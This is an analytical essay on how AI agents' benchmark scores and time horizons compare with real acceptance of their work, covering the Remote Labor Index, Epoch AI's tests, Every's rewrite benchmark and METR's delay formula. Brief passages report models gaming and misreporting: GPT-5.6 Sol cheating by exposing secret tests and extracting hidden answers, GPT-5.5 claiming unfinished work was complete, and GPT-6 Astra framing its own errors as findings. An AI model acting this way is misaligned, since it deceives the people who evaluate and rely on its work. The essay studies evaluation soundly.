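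The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and METR says later models might perform differently. It is also unclear from the data whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates was growing or shrinking. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but only 4.1 points a year faster among models that led the field at release, with a standard error of 12.1. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* also assesses the code quality of newer models, but its tasks are much harder, so its scores can't be used to estimate how many working fixes a maintainer would now reject.

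### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

Unlike maintainers, who review changes to code they know well, a client who hires a freelancer may never look at the code and judges the work by whether it is what she ordered. Carl Brown compared what Devin delivered for an Upwork job with what the client had requested. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison systematically for 240 projects.

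Most of the projects were bought from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. Each includes the client's brief, any files that came with it, and the professional's finished product. The projects cover fields including architecture, product design, video, data analysis and games. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version of the work. Three people compare this with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items on a list and still look unprofessional.

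The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy because almost everything the agents submitted was clearly unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. For example, a video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Some web games worked but had graphics well below a professional standard. Agents did better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

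By the summer of 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A sceptic still quoting the 2.5% figure from 13 months earlier would have understated the best rate by a factor of more than 16.

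Some of the early rise came from a better set-up. For the summer results, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, added a tool for operating desktop programs, and installed more than 30 professional applications. Each project could take up to 24 hours. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, not far below the median price of hiring a professional.

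### When a 41% acceptance rate saves time

An agent whose work is usually unacceptable can still be worth using, provided that checking is cheap. Let *h* be the hours a job takes by hand, *c* the hours needed to check the agent's version, and *a* the chance that it is acceptable. If the client discards every bad version and has the job done by hand, the average time per job is:

c + (1 − a)h

This is less than *h* only if *a* is greater than *c/h*. For a job of 11.5 hours that takes one hour to check, the agent has to succeed more than 8.7% of the time. With the 2.5% rate of October 2025, trying the agent first would have raised the average to 12.2 hours. At 41.3%, the average falls to about 7.8 hours, a saving of nearly a third. A model can therefore start to save time while still failing at most jobs. The calculation leaves out the agent's price and the chance of repairing a bad version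 instead of discarding it.

The saving also depends on checking the work accurately. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both versions and decides whether a client would accept the AI's, and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The automated judge still ranked the models well, so it may be useful for tracking progress, but a client who relied on it would have paid for a lot of unusable work.

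One of the center's examples would have made an excellent public demonstration. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge could discover these flaws only by opening the model in the right program.

The automation rate doesn't apply directly to programming, or even to all freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client. They also left out back-end development, which is work on the parts of a web service that users don't see, because judges can't easily assess it in a browser. The index therefore contains very little of the work at which coding agents have been strongest, and none of the long exchanges in which clients change their minds.

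The models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer, so the center decided against calculating time horizons of the kind METR uses for software. Some work that would take a person hours, such as coding or digital art, took the models minutes, but they failed at transcribing music.

The index also has no equivalent of METR's 68%. It counts the professional's version as a success by definition and doesn't measure how often a second freelancer, working from the same brief, would have matched it. If that figure were 70%, a 41.3% rate would look much better than it does next to an assumed 100%.

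### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Employers expect a new colleague to produce a finished file, but also to find the relevant documents, pick up the house style and notice when a result makes no sense. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, testing AI on them, and repeating the tests as models improve. He tried this with tasks from his own job, and the AI failed all of them.

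Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a larger round that October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of new studies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

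The graders used the standard that Epoch AI applies to its staff, split into a list of requirements for each task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The unmet requirements could also be the harder ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

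A month later, Hong published results for newer models, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's general index of capability. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor on a task that involved analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety had noticed that its agents were similarly optimistic about their own work, so it gave each one a separate critic.

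In the same month, Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41.3% of freelance projects and on none of Epoch's tasks. The two tests differ in both their standards and their jobs. Each freelance project in the index comes with a brief containing everything needed to complete it, while a designer at Epoch has to work out from earlier charts what a good chart looks like. When Fable 5.1 had to do this, its graph was cluttered with information, while the human designer's was clean and simple.

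Epoch's way of choosing tasks also made a score of zero more likely. Before the October round, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks makes the test more useful for measuring what models can't yet do, but it also means that a model that fails every task may still be able to do some of Epoch's work. With only 11 tasks, even a model that could do 20% of such work to the full standard would fail all of them about 9% of the time.

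The share of requirements a model meets is easy to confuse with the share of tasks it completes. Someone who hears that Fable 5.2 scored 82% might expect to use four out of five of its reports as they stand, while someone who hears that it completed no tasks might not bother to open them. A report that meets 82% of the requirements could badly mislead a reader who can't tell what is wrong with it, but it could save an experienced researcher most of a day if she can find the problems quickly.

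### A rewrite that scored like a senior engineer's

In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), a model scored in the same range as experienced engineers on one demanding job. Every is a media and software company that makes Proof, an online editor in which several people can work on a document at once. After its launch, Proof crashed repeatedly and locked users out of their documents. In the benchmark's prompt, the company calls Proof's code "vibecoded slop", meaning bad code that an AI wrote from loose instructions, and asks the model how it would build the system if it could start again.

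The underlying fault was that several parts of the program could each change which version of the document was current. The database held one version, the live editing session held another, and repair routines could overwrite either. A good rewrite makes one of these parts the authority, sends every change through it, and deletes the rest. This is harder than adding a feature because the engineer has to understand why each old part existed and keep the protections that earlier crashes had made necessary.

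Every froze the code as it stood on March 17, 2026, and cut the agents off from the web and from later human repairs. Two senior engineers rewrote the same code. A scoring guide gives up to 25 points for simplifying the system and up to 25 for evidence that it still works correctly and preserves the lessons from past crashes. The other 50 points cover the plan, the removal of old routes for changing a document, the connections between the parts, and whether saved work survives a restart.

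The engineers' rewrites scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63 and GPT-5.5 scored 62.5. Claude Opus 4.7, released earlier the same year, scored 33.5. It got two of the 25 points for simplification, while Fable 5 got 24.

The two-point lead over one of the engineers means nothing, because graders can differ by more than that on the same code. Two AI graders gave the rewrite by Opus 4.7 scores of 29 and 38. Every had also used the engineers' rewrites to set the scale. The 28-point lead over Opus 4.8 is more interesting, but the models didn't get the same help. After the shared opening prompt, Every told Fable 5 to build the rewrite and then check each rule in its plan against the code and the tests. Every had GPT-5.5 carry out a plan by Opus 4.7, and twice challenged it over work it had wrongly reported as complete.

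Each model's score comes from one selected run. Even if Every had run Fable 5 only once and would have published the result whatever it was, one success in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate. More attempts would narrow this interval, but only for Proof. Even a hundred excellent rewrites of that editor would not show how the model handles an old payroll system that nobody on the staff fully understands. That would require testing several different systems, and one run on each of ten systems would be more informative than ten runs on one.

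Still, this result challenges any claim made in June 2026 that agents can only add new code to old and can't take a tangled system apart. It is reasonably consistent with the increasingly messy code in *SlopCodeBench*, because the standard prompt there asked only for working features, while Every asked for a simpler structure and kept pushing until it got one.

Every's result also came from graders who read the code and the evidence for it. A stricter test would count crashes while thousands of people edited documents in the new version for a few months.

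### More code and somewhat more software

Such a count of crashes would measure one product in use. Two studies from 2026 looked at programmers' output on a much larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted, or took back out of its code, didn't rise.

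This is better evidence than a count of lines, because it covers a whole workforce and includes a check on quality. If AI had mainly produced careless changes, reversions should have become more common. But only a serious and visible fault gets a change reverted, and duplicated or confusing code can stay in a product for years. Because the number of changes doubled while the share reverted stayed the same, the company also has twice as many reversions to handle.

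The order to double output makes the doubling harder to interpret, because a developer told to submit twice as many pull requests can either do twice as much work or split the same work into smaller pieces. METR had ruled this out in its productivity trials by defining each task before deciding whether to allow AI. In an ordinary company, the number of changes is both a target and a measurement, so some of the increase may be a response to the target.

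According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

It's tempting to conclude that most of the extra code was worthless, but there is a simpler explanation. A release also takes planning, testing, review and decisions about what to build. If releases rise by 30%, the average time for each falls to 1/1.3, or 77%, of what it was. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast, as a 180% increase would suggest, and everything else took as long as before. If coding used to make up a share *s* of the work, then:

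1 − s(1 − 1/2.8) = 0.77

This gives a share of about 36%, which is plausible for programming jobs. The two figures could therefore mean that good code has to wait for people to test and approve it, that a lot of code is wasted, or that each release contains more than it used to. We would need to know what was in the releases to tell which explanation is right.

A 30% increase in released software is still a large effect for a technology this new. It is much smaller than the 180% increase in coding activity would lead someone to expect, but a person who had read only METR's 2025 trial might expect a slight decrease.

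Downloads are harder still to interpret. People have limited time for new apps, so if every developer releases 30% more of them, the average app may well get fewer users without being any worse. Download counts also leave out software that somebody builds for a single purpose and never releases. The owner of a cheese shop may get an agent to write a program for pricing by weight and use it every working day, but it will not appear in a count of releases or downloads.

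## How a first success relates to later reliable work

A study of whether people accept an agent's work describes the models available at the time, and later models may do much better. The best rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. In October 2025, someone who had seen an agent complete one freelance project well might have guessed that many more successes would soon follow. That guess would have been a better guide to 2026 than the 2.5% rate, although the rate described agents more accurately at the time.

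Measurements also take time to appear. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its time-horizon tests on a model, may publish the results much later, and skips some models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when Metavert read METR's results page in October 2026, the last logged update was from May 8. The page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. Companies' unreleased models can be even further ahead. For early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and thought internal models probably reached 16 or more.

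### Forecasts made from early results

Willison predicted that a browser built mostly by AI would arrive in 2029, but he had already tried a rough one by January 2026. That early success gives little indication of when anyone could ask an agent for a dependable browser and get one.

People who measure models professionally have made similar mistakes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the November update by Kinniment and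 colleagues put the horizons of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week. That is around the top of Cotra's range, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that one curve in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, required four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5.2, released in December, reached about 66 minutes.

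### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Horizons are lengths of human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

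P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability *p* gives the formula that METR (2026) published in a note on its modelling assumptions:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model's 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times its 80% horizon, where β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours. If β is 2, the 80% horizon is eight hours. The published horizons for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview imply a β of about 0.8, which makes its 50% horizon nearly six times its 80% horizon.

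The curve is this shallow because length is only a rough guide to difficulty. If it were a perfect guide, a model would pass every task below some length and fail every task above it, and the two horizons would be the same. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

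An 80% horizon therefore describes a group of tasks. The model may succeed every time or never on one particular job of that length, and repeating the job won't bring its success rate closer to 80%.

### Turning the two horizons into a delay

Suppose both horizons double every *d* months and the 50% horizon stays *r* times as long as the 80% one. Before a model can do today's 50% tasks with 80% success, the 80% horizon has to grow by a factor of *r*. That takes log₂(r) doublings:

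delay = d × log₂(r)

With *r* = 5 and *d* = 4, the delay is about nine months. METR's data file, as Metavert copied it in October 2026, has both horizons for six recent models. It puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, or 4.24 months, which gives these delays:

| Model | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Ratio | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
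| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 (52–159) | 4.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 (24–109) | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 186 (96–402) | 5.6 | 10.6 |

The delay is between nine and just over 11 months for five of the six models. Opus 4.6 is the outlier, probably because of noise, since its interval is so wide. The doubling time is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is 104 to 158 days, which alone would put the delay for Mythos Preview between 8.5 and 13 months. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports from METR's November update, that delay would be nine months.

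Two older models allow a rough check of the formula. OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, so the formula predicts that the 80% horizon would reach 92 minutes about nine months later. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90 minutes at 80% in February 2026, after ten months. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. The formula predicts that the 80% horizon would reach that length in about ten months, and Mythos Preview had passed it after eight. METR measured the older models on an earlier set of tasks, and the doubling time comes partly from these same models, so the check mostly confirms that the trend continued.

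The calculation assumes that both horizons keep growing at the same steady rate. METR says the two trends have been very similar so far. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, reports that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. All the 80% horizons in the table are now past this easy range, and progress through it is a poor guide to later speed.

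In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If an error multiplies all the human times by the same factor, it does not change the ratio between the horizons or, therefore, the delay.

A more serious problem for anyone watching a showcase is that the formula starts from a 50% success rate. The same curve gives the delay between any two success rates, *p* and *q*:

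delay = (d/β) × log₂[(q/(1 − q)) / (p/(1 − p))]

For a presenter who succeeded in one attempt out of ten, *p* may be only 0.1. With the figures for Mythos Preview, going from 10% to 80% takes about 27 months, compared with 10.6 months from 50%. Going from 50% to 95% takes 22 months, and to 99% takes 35. These last figures are very rough because they depend on the far end of the curve, which METR doesn't consider measurable. METR publishes no 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

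### Games, coding agents and a program about blocks

Willison (2026), in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, describes an ability that took longer to become useful. Models had been able to make things that looked like games for quite a while, and he had published experiments with them as recently as August, but he didn't think they could design a fun one. In October he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make a game "a LOT more fun", and by his account it did. Within a few weeks he had four games he enjoyed playing, without having looked at any of the code.

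Tree Appreciator, a game in which the player looks for three small differences between two computer-generated trees, came from a single prompt. Another game, set in a fantasy village called Emberwick, took several. Willison first asked for buildings whose walls turn transparent when the player goes inside, then for hills, tunnels and a cave with a sleeping troll.

Users of WebDev Arena were already asking for games in early 2025, so the first wave of generated games came roughly 20 months before the ones Willison enjoyed. That gap is about twice the delay in the table, but it measures a different change. A model can become more reliable at making playable games without getting better at making enjoyable ones, because a program can check whether a game starts but not whether people want to play it again.

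His account is still a showcase, because he names four successes without saying how many attempts disappointed him. He also says his view that GPT-6 Astra isn't quite as good is an impression, not the result of a thorough study. Several people he met at a conference had similar experiences, which makes it less likely that he was just lucky.

Coding agents as a whole took about as long to become reliable. Cognition showed Devin doing freelance work in March 2024, and Willison says agents became reliable everyday tools for software engineers in November 2025, 20 months later. Between those dates, Answer.AI tried Devin on 20 tasks and got three successes. A viewer of the first video would have been right to expect useful agents within two years, but would probably have been disappointed by a subscription bought in the winter of 2024–25.

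Some demonstrations come decades before the broader ability that viewers expect from them. Around 1970, SHRDLU could discuss its simulated blocks in fluent English, and a viewer might reasonably have expected programs to discuss any other subject within a few years. Nobody managed to extend its method that far. Machines that could hold open-ended conversations became common about half a century later, with language models that learn from text instead of following hand-written rules like SHRDLU's. The delay formula would have been useless in 1970 because it only works when an ability is already improving at a steady rate.

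It's hard to find an equally clear failure among recent coding showcases, partly because most are less than two years old. The nearest candidate is unattended work that must keep every detail right through many changes, since strict scores on SlopCodeBench have hardly moved, though less demanding scores on the same test rose. Carlini's C compiler suggests progress instead, because the first of the earlier Claude models he tried could barely produce a working compiler.

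### How tests understate ability

A test measures a model together with its harness, time limit and instructions, and any of these can limit the model's performance. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, did much better on SWE-bench Pro in Codex than in a plain command-line harness. METR tries to avoid this by adjusting its set-up on a small group of practice tasks before the real test, and by checking whether the agent ran out of tokens. Many other tests use one standard harness for every model. They also tend to leave out the fault reports a user would give, which helped agents finish more tasks in FeatureLoop.

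Faulty tasks distort measured time horizons most at high success rates. Suppose a model's true 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 16 hours, and its true 80% horizon is four hours. If a tenth of the tasks at every length are impossible, the model must pass 89% of the sound ones to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on tasks of up to two hours. This halves the measured 80% horizon, while the 50% horizon falls only to about 13 hours. The apparent delay between reaching 50% and 80% success on tasks of the same length also grows from 8.5 months to 11. Some of the gap between occasional and reliable success may therefore come from faulty tasks.

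METR's human times can make models look worse as well. They exclude failed attempts, so a task that most of the professionals failed can count as short if somebody finished it quickly. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these failures, the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

### How tests overstate ability

METR gives several reasons why its time horizons overstate what a model can do in ordinary work. The professionals whose times it used were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that software can't grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole.

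The longest time horizons have the weakest support. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite used for the table, and according to Metavert, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it acknowledged that the newest models already succeeded at most of its tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) soon described the larger version as nearly saturated too. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that the times given for people to complete them are mostly estimates.

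Models also sometimes pass by cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Metavert gives the resulting 50% horizons as about 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Its reviewers also rejected at least 16% of other models' apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

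Companies' own records suggest that agents' time horizons are much shorter on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents performed on its researchers' tasks. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

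In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used such data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 and nine minutes. He calculated that METR's chart would suggest horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. However, he didn't compare the same tasks, and he based the longer horizons on the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index, not direct measurements. He also discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, which would shorten an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one.

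Even so, the records suggest a longer delay for everyday work. If OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of about three hours on such tasks and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the first is about 11 times the second. With METR's doubling time, 80% success would trail 50% success by 15 months. Naam argues that horizons on real work have been growing much more slowly than METR's, which would make the delay longer.
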